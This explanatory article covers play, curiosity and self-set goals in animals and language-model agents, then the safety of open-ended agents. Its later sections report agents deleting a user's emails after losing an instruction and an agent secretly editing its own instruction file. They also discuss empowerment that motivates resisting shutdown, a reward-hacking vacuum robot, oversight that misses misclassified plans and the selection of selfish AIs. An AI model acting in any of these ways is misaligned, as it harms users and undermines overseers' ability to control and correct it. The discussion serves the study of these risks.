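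If curiosity leads every generation of infants to play with their voices, and they adjust their sounds to match their neighbours', a group can develop a shared set of sounds before anyone uses it for language. Simulations of populations have produced such shared sounds, though their designers programmed the babbling directly rather than having it arise from curiosity. The sounds can then take on a new function, such as communication, a change biologists call exaptation. Selection can favour individuals who use the sounds well.

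The proposal explains how useful skills could appear without selection for each one. Oudeyer and Smith's account of the origin of curiosity itself relies partly on Singh and colleagues, whom they cite as showing that rewarding learning can be better than specific adaptations. But the best reward functions in Boxes and Foraging rewarded opening boxes and untried actions rather than learning itself. The robot's engineers also gave it a voice and a partner that always answered. Because the robot sought better predictions, its behaviour is evidence of what curiosity can produce rather than of how goal-setting evolved.

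Oudeyer and Smith expect curiosity to influence behaviour less in species that face severe competition for survival, because fear and caution will usually override it. They consider the interaction between these motives an open question.

### By-product, surplus energy or signal?

Play may have no function of its own. Dolphins that blow bubbles to trap fish sometimes blow them when there are no fish, perhaps because animals tend to repeat what has worked elsewhere. If such habits do little harm, selection need not remove them. Simple repetition doesn't explain why children followed the spiral, since every child who fetched the stickers for a practical reason went straight to them. But inventing goals could be a by-product of abilities, such as planning and imagination, that evolved for other purposes. Chu and Schulz suggest instead that arbitrary problems are rewarding because they make people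 think of plans and ideas they would otherwise miss. Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Play* calls this speculative, and the experiments did not test whether the children had more ideas afterwards.

Another old explanation is that well-fed young animals play to use up surplus energy. This predicts more play when food is plentiful, but so does the idea that play is useful practice, because well-fed animals can more easily spare the energy to practise. Also, if researchers count behaviour as play only when an animal isn't under stress, play will appear to go with good conditions whatever its function. Nor does surplus energy explain why play takes the forms it does, since a child could use just as much energy by running back and forth.

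Play could also signal to others how fit an animal is. Needless difficulty would suit this purpose, because a weak animal couldn't spare the effort. In the sticker task, however, most children took the long way round with nobody in sight, since the parent and experimenter stayed outside the room. The children were probably not showing off, though a habit that spread because it impressed others might persist without an audience. Chu and Schulz think different explanations may be true of different kinds of play. To find out whether play itself improves survival, researchers would have to limit it in some young animals while giving them the same food, exercise and company as others, then count how many offspring each group left.

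## Do language-model agents set goals when given none?

A language-model agent is a program that sends a large language model a record of what has happened so far, carries out the action in the model's reply, adds the result to the record and repeats. It can describe a goal before it has any experience of pursuing one, because the model's training text is full of people's plans, hobbies and ambitions.

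Such an agent, placed in a simulated room with a ball and a bucket, may state that it will throw the ball in from three metres away. That sentence describes an outcome and implies a test for it, which are the two parts of the pair (z, R). But the agent has never thrown anything in that room, so it can't determine which distances are easy, impossible or achievable with practice. The throwing arm, by contrast, had a precise record of its own throws, but engineers had fixed its goal space.

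An agent without a task may therefore talk about goals only because people write that way about their free time. Researchers have to look at what the agent does to tell whether it has set itself a goal.

### Four tests

An agent that has set a goal should return to it after an interruption, and should stop or move on once it has succeeded. Staying busy is not enough to show that an agent has set a goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" in 400 recorded moments from three text-based environments. Models could still keep acting, sometimes after acknowledging that the task was missing. They had the record of earlier actions, so they could continue whatever it seemed to be leading to.

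The agent's choice of goals should also depend on how competent it is. Suppose two copies of an agent start with the same memory, but in one copy's world the ball slips at random. If both choose throwing games in 30 of their next 100 free sessions, their choices don't depend on how well they throw. If the copy whose ball slips turns to stacking boxes or tries easier throws, it is using what it has learned about its own abilities.

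An agent that practises on goals it sets itself should perform better later, including on goals that someone else picks. Comparing it with an agent that hasn't practised shows whether it learned anything. To test whether choosing its own goals helped, researchers also need a third agent that practises for the same amount of time on goals set by someone else.

Finally, the goals should stay the same when the prompt is reworded. If an agent builds towers when told "do what you want" but writes poems when told "it is entirely up to you", the prompt is determining much of the choice.

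An agent with an assigned task could also pass the tests of persistence and practice. We have better evidence that the goals depend on the agent if they change with its competence and stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. In each cycle, the model could store and read memories, send messages to a human operator and write text. Its closing reflections and plans became the input to the next cycle. It had no world to act in and could not run code. The system prompt described it as a "task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" that could do what it wanted and had to choose what to explore.

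Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | Designing a search algorithm based on ants, with a "negative pheromone" that marks bad routes |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | Predicting its own first action in the next cycle, wrongly |
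| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | Comparing its identity to a jazz improvisation |

The o3 agent persisted with its ant project for ten cycles, moving from notes on ant colonies to an algorithm, a simulation program and a list of four bugs in that program. But it couldn't run the simulation, so it never found out whether its idea worked.

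Szeider concludes that the models have stable tendencies, because three of them followed the same pattern in every run. This evidence is weak because he used settings at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so similar runs were to be expected, although Grok 4 still produced all three patterns. The paper also describes the patterns without giving a procedure for assigning runs to them.

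The operator also influenced some runs. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, he described the experiment as free investigation. An Opus agent turned from philosophy to scientific theories after he questioned its use of Gödel's theorems. The o3 runs were less exposed to this influence, since those agents sent an average of 0.7 messages, compared with 7.7 for Opus.

### Most agents read and did nothing else

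A much larger study, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), found far less activity. The researchers gave ten models a folder of invented working files from a public service, such as a city's budget proposals, and an open instruction such as "Do what you want." Agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of the 1,800 runs, which lasted up to 50 turns. In 80.3 per cent of runs, they wrote no file and carried on until they ran out of turns or time. They produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7 per cent of runs, compared with 86.0 per cent when the researchers asked for a summary.

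These figures may miss some goals, because an agent that set out to understand the budget would count as idle, even though one that wrote "hello world" would count as productive. The agents also had no way to ask a person anything, and in 32.4 per cent of runs they said they needed an instruction.

Claude Sonnet 4 kept up an inquiry in all three of its runs in Szeider's study, but produced something in only 32.2 per cent of its runs in the other study. The two studies measured different things, since Szeider's agents needed only to write text. They also ran the model in different environments, and Szeider's prompt called for exploration. What a model does when given no goal may therefore depend heavily on the program around it.

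Kozachek and Srivastava also tested rewordings on two small models. Each model produced similar kinds of files across wordings, but the amount of activity changed. In the budget scenario, Llama 3.1 8B produced something in 53 per cent of runs with the original wording, and in 80 and 100 per cent with two rewordings. But a repeat of the original wording also gave 100 per cent, so the apparent effect of wording may be ordinary variation between runs.

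Most of the ten models were small or fairly old, and later ones may behave differently. In a further test, the researchers asked agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, which is already a request to find a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one of the problems hidden in the records in 87 per cent of runs, while six of the other nine models never did.

### When the program asks for a task

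Some designers avoid inactivity by requiring the agent to generate a goal. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent around Qwen3-4B, a small model, and had it write a task for itself before doing anything else. The agent could read and write files, and it kept notes between runs. Its prompt encouraged it to be curious.

Without requests from a user, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that recognise square numbers. It solved such tasks well, but Nachkov and colleagues point out that they are common in the model's training data. The agent repeated tasks that it had forgotten to record. It explored its files only when the prompt encouraged this, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. Feedback from a user changed its next task, but it did not store the feedback, so the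 effect soon disappeared.

*GenericAgent* describes a program with even less choice of goals. In one overnight session, the program started work after its user had been away for 30 minutes. It picked tasks from built-in inspection and self-improvement routines, under a policy that ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

An agent required to propose a task will always have a goal, so having one is not evidence that it would set goals unprompted. In these two systems, the agents' goals came largely from familiar exercises or a prepared set of routines.

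### Thirty hours on an island

The best evidence for goal-setting comes from *Is this machine playing?*, in which researchers at MIT built a simulated island with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. No model could have read about this island during training. The agent, Eko, received the positions and shapes of objects as text. It could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

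Thirteen copies, all using Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours there. Every hour, the researchers cleared the model's working record and put the objects back where they had started. The agent kept its own files, including a log of events and notes on what it had learned.

The researchers gave Eko no task. A persona file described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. The first message was "Begin", and whenever the model stopped, it received an automatic request to continue doing whatever it wanted.

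The agents built towers, climbed platforms, arranged cubes into letters and constellations, bowled with the rock and tested the island's physics. Eight of the 13 reached the Spire, the highest point, which agents cannot reach by jumping alone. One drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. The researchers drew up a list of activities from the recordings and had a language model label how each agent spent its time. In five runs each, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 showed a much narrower range of activities.

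In one session, an agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks and recorded 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds, but a single thrown block took about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It cancelled the record, required each block to complete its flight, and then managed ten cycles in 30.7 seconds. It kept the outcome (z) and tightened the scoring rule (R). Merely talking about goals would not have required the agent to check its claim against the island's physics.

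### Did the practice help?

The researchers then gave the agents four goals they had not known about in advance. Each agent had one hour per goal, and the researchers compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 new ones. Both groups used the same model weights, so only the files differed.

| Assigned goal | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
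| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The researchers edited the agents' files to find out which notes mattered. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough makes new cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of making cubes from one agent's files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. Another agent had discovered that throwing a block while jumping sends it much higher. Without that note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one minute to land a block on the Spire.

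Notes could also do harm. One agent had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. Erasing this false claim made its towers taller. The researchers repeated each edit five times per goal, but always with the same agent's files, so the size of these effects may not be typical.

These results show that the agents learned from what they did. No group practised goals chosen by somebody else, so the results don't show that the agents did better by choosing their own goals than by spending the 30 hours another way.

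It is less clear whether the agents chose goals according to their competence. The agent that drew figures had noted, wrongly, that jumping barely lifted it off the ground and that climbing was a dead end. It never reached a platform. The agent seems to have chosen its goals based on its recorded ability, but this is a single case. The researchers tested edited files only on assigned goals, so they did not find out whether correcting that note would have made the agent start climbing in its free time.

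### Which of the four abilities do they have?

| Study | Represents goals | Generates goals | Selects goals | Learns to achieve them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | In words, seldom with a test it could run | Yes | Yes, on an unknown basis | Not tested |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | In words | In a minority of runs | In a minority of runs | Not tested |
| Nachkov and colleagues | In words | Yes, as a compulsory step | Yes, influenced by notes and feedback | Not measured |
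| *Is this machine playing?* | In words, often with a measurable test | Yes | Yes, perhaps influenced by recorded ability | Yes, through its notes |

In all four cases, the ability to represent goals came from training on text rather than from the agent's own experience. The island agents still meet Colas and colleagues' minimal standard because they select their own goals, and they are the only ones of the four that also have good evidence of learning. As with Agent57, the label "autotelic" applies to the whole system, since the language model by itself would often have ended its turn and waited.

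### Are the goals borrowed?

One objection is that people supplied these goals indirectly, through the prompt, the loop or the training text. A model trained to follow instructions may treat "you are naturally curious" as an instruction to find something to do. Default prompts can also discourage agents from setting their own goals. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six long-running agents whose self-initiated messages came to outweigh their replies. The software behind them had come with default instructions describing the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals.

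The loop an agent runs in also affects whether it stays active. Before the island researchers introduced hourly resets, their agents became less active after a few hours and often idled. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with lasting memory and access to tools, reports that the agents did not show the expected autonomous behaviour without explicit instructions from their operators.

Bowling and constellations are human inventions, so these ideas may have come from the training text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a key could influence an agent's route through a grid even when there was no door to open. The paper suggests that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

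The strongest reply is that an agent can borrow an idea for a goal and still set the goal itself. Children also take most of their games from other people. The test is whether the agent adapts the idea to its situation and learns from the attempt. Five agents run without the persona file and with a much shorter prompt showed no clear difference in their range of activities. The agents also could not have learned from any text how this particular island worked. Six of them discovered that a thrown object takes on some of the thrower's speed, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed. One of the six predicted that a block thrown while falling would rise less than one thrown from standing, and measured peaks of 16.3 and 19.6 respectively.

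This reply is convincing against the claim that the agents only talked about goals, but it is weaker on where the goals came from. The shorter prompt kept the note-taking templates, which prompted the agent to record techniques, label hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. Some of the experiments may have been a response to those templates. The hypothesis that a moving thrower adds speed is also ordinary physics, so the model could have taken it from text, though not the result.

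The island agents are therefore evidence that a system can pursue and learn from goals nobody assigned. But they drew on the writing of people, whose ability to set goals had already evolved, so they can't show whether that ability can arise without a human source or whether selection would produce it from simpler drives.

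## What can a designer still control when an agent sets its own goals?

The agents on the island chose their own activities, but the researchers decided which objects the island held, what the agents could do with them and when each session ended. The designer of a household robot faces similar decisions. Such a robot might have one arm and practise for eight hours a day while its owner is out, making 400 attempts at goals it has set itself. The designer can restrict the goals it can set, the rule it uses to choose among them and the movements it can make. People can also teach, overrule or stop it.

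### The goal space

If the designer gives a robot a list of 12 objects, such as cushions and plastic cups, and 10 places to put them, the robot can choose from 120 goals. It can't set itself the goal of putting a knife on the sofa, because knives aren't on the list, and the designer can test every goal before the robot goes on sale.

The list limits which goals the robot pursues, but not what else happens while it pursues them. A robot trying to put a cup on a shelf may still push a vase off it. Skills also carry over between goals, so a robot that learns to open a drawer to put a cup away can open the knife drawer too.

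A designer can't list every goal to forbid if the robot makes up goals in words. A robot that recombined sentences as IMAGINE does could turn "put the cup in the sink" and "put the cat on the sofa" into "put the cat in the sink". The designer could rule out goals that involve the cat, but only after thinking of the problem.

### The rule for choosing goals

If the robot follows learning progress, it won't spend the day on goals it can't learn to control, such as where the cat sleeps. But learning progress doesn't measure damage. Suppose recent progress is 0.02 for cushions, 0.10 for plastic cups and 0.30 for wine glasses. If the robot divides 80 per cent of its practice time in proportion to progress and the rest evenly, it spends 64 per cent of that time on the glasses.

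The designer could set the glasses' progress to zero in the formula. The agent would still spend a third of the evenly shared 20 per cent of its attempts on them, or about 27 a day. If one attempt in 50 breaks a glass, the owner loses about one every two days. To prevent this, the designer has to remove the glasses from the goal space or change the even share as well.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) suggests a novelty budget, which limits how far each new product of a system may differ from the last. For example, the robot might place objects at most 2 centimetres higher than it has already mastered. This gives people time to notice where the practice is heading. But a robot that went 2 centimetres higher every day would be reaching a metre higher after 50 days, so the designer would also need to set a fixed maximum height.

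### Limits on action during practice

The designer can cap a robot arm's speed and force, lock some doors, or have a second program block movements that it rates as dangerous. These limits apply whatever the goal, so they can prevent some accidents that a list of goals can't. They fail when the harm depends on something they don't measure, as when a push too gentle to break anything turns on a gas hob.

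Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask how a search can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. They propose a simple benchmark in which a program must discover as many different behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. This is hard because the program must recognise a bad behaviour before trying it. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour that people already know is safe, though this also rules out discoveries further away.

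A robot can practise in simulation without breaking anything real, but it may still cause breakages when it uses what it has learned in a home. If the simulated cups are sturdier than the real ones, a grip that worked in simulation may crush a real cup. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from failures of this kind. They suggest training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one. This is cheaper than building robots, but even the more accurate simulator only approximates a home.

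### Teaching and veto

The owner could read the robot's plans each evening and delete any she dislikes. This can catch problems that the designer could not foresee, such as an heirloom on the shelf. But reading 400 plans at ten seconds each takes 67 minutes, so many owners would soon approve them unread. Sheth and colleagues describe layered oversight, in which a program that uses little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to the next layer. If it passes on one plan in 20, the owner needs just over three minutes, but she never sees the dangerous plans that the program misclassifies as harmless.

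An agent can also lose an instruction. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its user's behalf. One agent had been told to ask before acting on an email inbox. When its working memory filled up, the program compressed it and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. In another reported case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. The first agent was working on an assigned task, so its failure isn't evidence about self-set goals. But a household robot that kept its owner's vetoes in the same kind of memory could lose them too. The designer can reduce this risk by storing vetoes where the robot can't edit them.

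Teaching can influence which goals the robot discovers. IMAGINE and the agents in ScienceWorld learned goals that a partner described to them, so an owner who comments only on tidying would steer a similar robot towards tidying. Those experiments did not test whether an agent gives up a goal when its partner objects.

### The decision to stop

A designer can set a timer to end practice before the owner comes home. Without one, a robot that practises until it stops improving may never finish, because people keep moving things and buying new ones. An off switch helps only if someone is there to press it, and the user in the email case could not halt the agent remotely. Switching the robot off doesn't remove the skills and habits it has learned, so the designer also needs a way to restore an earlier version.

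Knowing when to stop requires a measure of risk, and the risk changes as the robot learns. Sheth and colleagues define the estimated risk of something the system might do later as

R = E[ h | M ]

where h is the harm it would do and M is what an observer has learned about the system so far. They count it as acceptably safe if R is no higher than a chosen limit. The robot may be well below that limit in March, when it can only push cups about, and above it in June, when it can open the balcony door. A test in March therefore doesn't settle whether the robot should still be practising in June.

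### Four arguments for concern

| Premises | Conclusion | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Practice builds skills that are useful for other goals. Testers check only the uses they think of. | The robot may be able to do things that nobody has tested. | Agents finding techniques their designers did not expect, in simulation |
| Every attempt carries some risk. The robot makes many attempts with nobody present. | Practice will sometimes do harm. | Damage by agents with assigned tasks |
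| Control over the home makes more goals learnable. The robot favours whatever helps it learn. | The robot will seek more control. | Simulated agents seeking control when designers made it their motive |
| Developers select robots by results. Different motives can produce the same results in tests. | The selected robot's motives may differ from the selection criterion. | Evolved animals, and searches for reward functions |

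Good evidence supports the first premise of the argument about skills, since practice on the island helped agents with some goals that researchers assigned later. But a skill does no harm until an accident, a bad instruction or a motive leads the robot to use it, so the argument needs another premise to show that harm would follow.

The argument about practice depends on the risk per attempt. At 400 attempts a day, a robot makes 100,000 attempts in 250 days. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fire, the chance of at least one fire is about 63 per cent. The same robot would have about a 90 per cent chance of completing a test of 10,000 attempts without a fire.

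### Empowerment

The argument about control draws on a quantity called *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent could influence what it will later sense. Salge and colleagues define it as

empowerment = the maximum of H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about what the agent will sense after it acts, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once its action is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

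Suppose the robot stands in a hall with three doors and can either stay there or enter any room whose door is open. With all three doors open, it can bring about four outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or two bits. With one door open it has one bit, and with every door shut or a flat battery it has none. The cat adds nothing, because its location is equally uncertain whatever the robot does. A robot that tried to maximise its empowerment would therefore keep its battery charged and the doors open, even if it had no plans for the other rooms. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would reduce its empowerment to zero.

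Earlier researchers had introduced the measure, partly to capture what drives such as accumulating money, leading a gang and staying healthy have in common. Salge and colleagues developed a faster way to estimate it and used it to control simulated agents in a world made of blocks. With no other motive, the agents rebuilt their world, dealing with hazards so that they stayed alive and could reach more of it. Agents with different bodies left different structures.

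Those agents sought control because their designers had made it their motive. A robot rewarded for learning progress might not seek it. When the robot practises opening a door, it is rewarded for getting better at opening doors, but not for the goals that become available in the next room. It may still enter that room and find more to do, but it has no lasting reason to keep the door open. It is more likely to seek control persistently if its designer rewards empowerment, or keeps whichever robots have learned most after a year. Even then, it need not keep expanding its territory. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent with a closely related reward could stay in a small area that offers many reachable states.

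Instrumental convergence, a more general version of the argument, is the claim that capable agents will tend to seek power, resources and self-preservation because these help with almost any goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects this claim because an agent trying to remove every possible obstacle to its goal would have to consider rust, termites, nesting birds and endless other things, and no computer could work through all the combinations. The paper argues that language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that are plausible in human writing, which also makes them unlikely to propose harmful steps, such as putting the cat in the sink.

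This is a good objection to an agent that plans everything in advance, but the household robot can find that a charged battery is useful without considering every obstacle. It also can't learn from human writing which shelf in this home is loose, and an improbable step may still occur in 100,000 attempts. The paper's other main claim is that AI is "allotelic", meaning that its goals always come from a user. The agents on the island are at least a partial counterexample, because they chose activities that no user had requested, although people wrote the prompt that encouraged them.

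### Motives that nobody selected

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which is what a designer wants, from the explicit incentives that drive a search for agents and from the incentives of the agents it produces. Suppose a company wants helpful robots, so it tests many versions in model homes and keeps those that leave the floors tidiest. One version aims to put things where they belong, and another aims to keep floors bare. The model homes have no pets, so the two behave alike and the company can't tell them apart, but in a home with a cat, the version that aims for bare floors might shut the cat in a cupboard.

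The company could also have chosen the wrong incentive. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt and discovers it can puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again. This robot does exactly what it is rewarded for. With the robot that likes bare floors, the company may have chosen a reasonable test and still got a motive it didn't want.

Natural selection provides the clearest real case of a mismatch between an agent's motives and what it was selected for, since animals have many motives other than reproduction. Ecoffet and colleagues note that human hunger evolved to make people eat enough, yet more people in rich countries die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. They also argue that such a mismatch can be good, because people can question the desires that evolution gave them and pursue justice or art, which contribute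 little to leaving offspring. But the human case gives no assurance that a robot's motives would turn out well.

### Can open-ended systems be made safe?

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by nature. They define such a system as one that keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Its products are novel if an observer who stops watching will always find some later product harder to predict, and learnable if watching for longer improves the observer's predictions. Long-run unpredictability follows directly from novelty, but learnability gives observers a reason to keep watching.

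A robot with 120 fixed goals doesn't meet the definition, because it eventually runs out of new things to do. Limiting the goal space is therefore a reasonable reply to this argument, although the robot may still reach its goals in unexpected ways and will discover less. Sheth and colleagues argue, but don't measure, that a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety all at once. A designer can soften this trade-off by letting the robot try almost anything in simulation but handle only cushions and plastic cups in the home.

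Another reply is that people can shape an agent after an open-ended process has produced it. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that evolution produced wolves and foxes, and that breeders turned wolves into dogs and made foxes tame within 30 generations. But they also mention the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest, which caused ecological havoc and had no effect on the pest. One difference is that the fox breeders decided which animals had young, whereas nobody controlled the toads after their release. Neither case shows that an individual robot would accept correction from its owner.

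Sheth and colleagues also consider the view that cooperation may emerge among agents without outside control, but reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in a freer one. They answer the objection that safety rules could slow useful research by saying that they want safety analysis before deployment, not broad limits on development. Their proposals, which they present as research directions rather than complete solutions, include oversight systems that evolve alongside the agents they monitor. These systems would need checking too.

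Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations, but propose experiments to find out how much control is possible. In one, researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random events. Designers could predict more from early tests if the copies developed in much the same way, but wide divergence would make a safe result in one run weak evidence that the next would be safe.

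### Does competition act as selection?

Competition may make it harder for a designer to set these controls as cautiously as she likes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets the three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, new versions resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some versions spread more than others. He concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. In one of his hypothetical examples, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law outperforms one told never to break it, because it has more options.

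We should separate this conclusion from a weaker one, that competition favours agents that practise on self-set goals. Several of the conditions that would favour such practice in animals also seem to hold for AI companies, though this is a judgement and not a finding from company data:

| Condition | Does it hold in AI development? |
|---|---|
| Cheap, protected practice | Largely, where a good simulator exists, although long searches use a lot of computing power |
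| Unknown later tasks | Yes for a general assistant, but not for a machine with one job |
| Skills that combine | Probably, since many chores share movements such as grasping |
| Rare or delayed rewards | Only partly, because developers can write tests and collect examples |
| A long time to use what was learned | Yes, because a company can copy a skill into later models |

A bird has to practise a skill even after watching an expert, but a company can copy one robot's skill to all its other robots overnight. The company may therefore need only a few robots that set their own goals, perhaps in a laboratory, and can sell robots that only follow instructions. Competition could then favour self-directed practice during development but not in customers' homes.

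The stronger conclusion needs more than Hendrycks's three conditions, since dogs and crops also met them while people controlled their breeding. Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI development with domestication. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people directing it. Tierra, a simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for computer memory, is an example of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved there, though people kept the simulation closed.

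The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests. He is right that people set the criterion, but a breeder may still get unwanted motives, as the company did with the robot that liked bare floors.

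Müller and colleagues object that breeders of AI select for intelligence, which weakens their control over it. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than people without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about household robots, because a chess program can only output moves, while a robot can reach its own charger and perhaps its own switch. Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops, and argues that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

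People may adopt autonomous agents before anyone has secured them. Sheth and colleagues report that OpenClaw gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. Some add-ons let agents change their own instructions and memory without asking. OpenClaw's growth is not evidence that agents spread by their own efforts.

AI development also differs from natural selection in how traits arise. Animals pass on mutations that occur without foresight, while developers can add a feature on purpose and remove it from the next version. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could also inherit what earlier ones learned and deliberately improve themselves, which would make their evolution much faster. Foresight gives designers more control than natural selection would, but they lose this advantage if the systems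 copy and spread themselves.

Müller and colleagues want reproduction to remain entirely under central human control. They warn that partial control could backfire, as when antibiotics leave behind the most resistant bacteria. If people tried to delete self-copying robots' software but missed some copies, those best at avoiding deletion would produce the next generation. Boudry accepts this reasoning and supports a ban on such systems, but expects a continuing contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.
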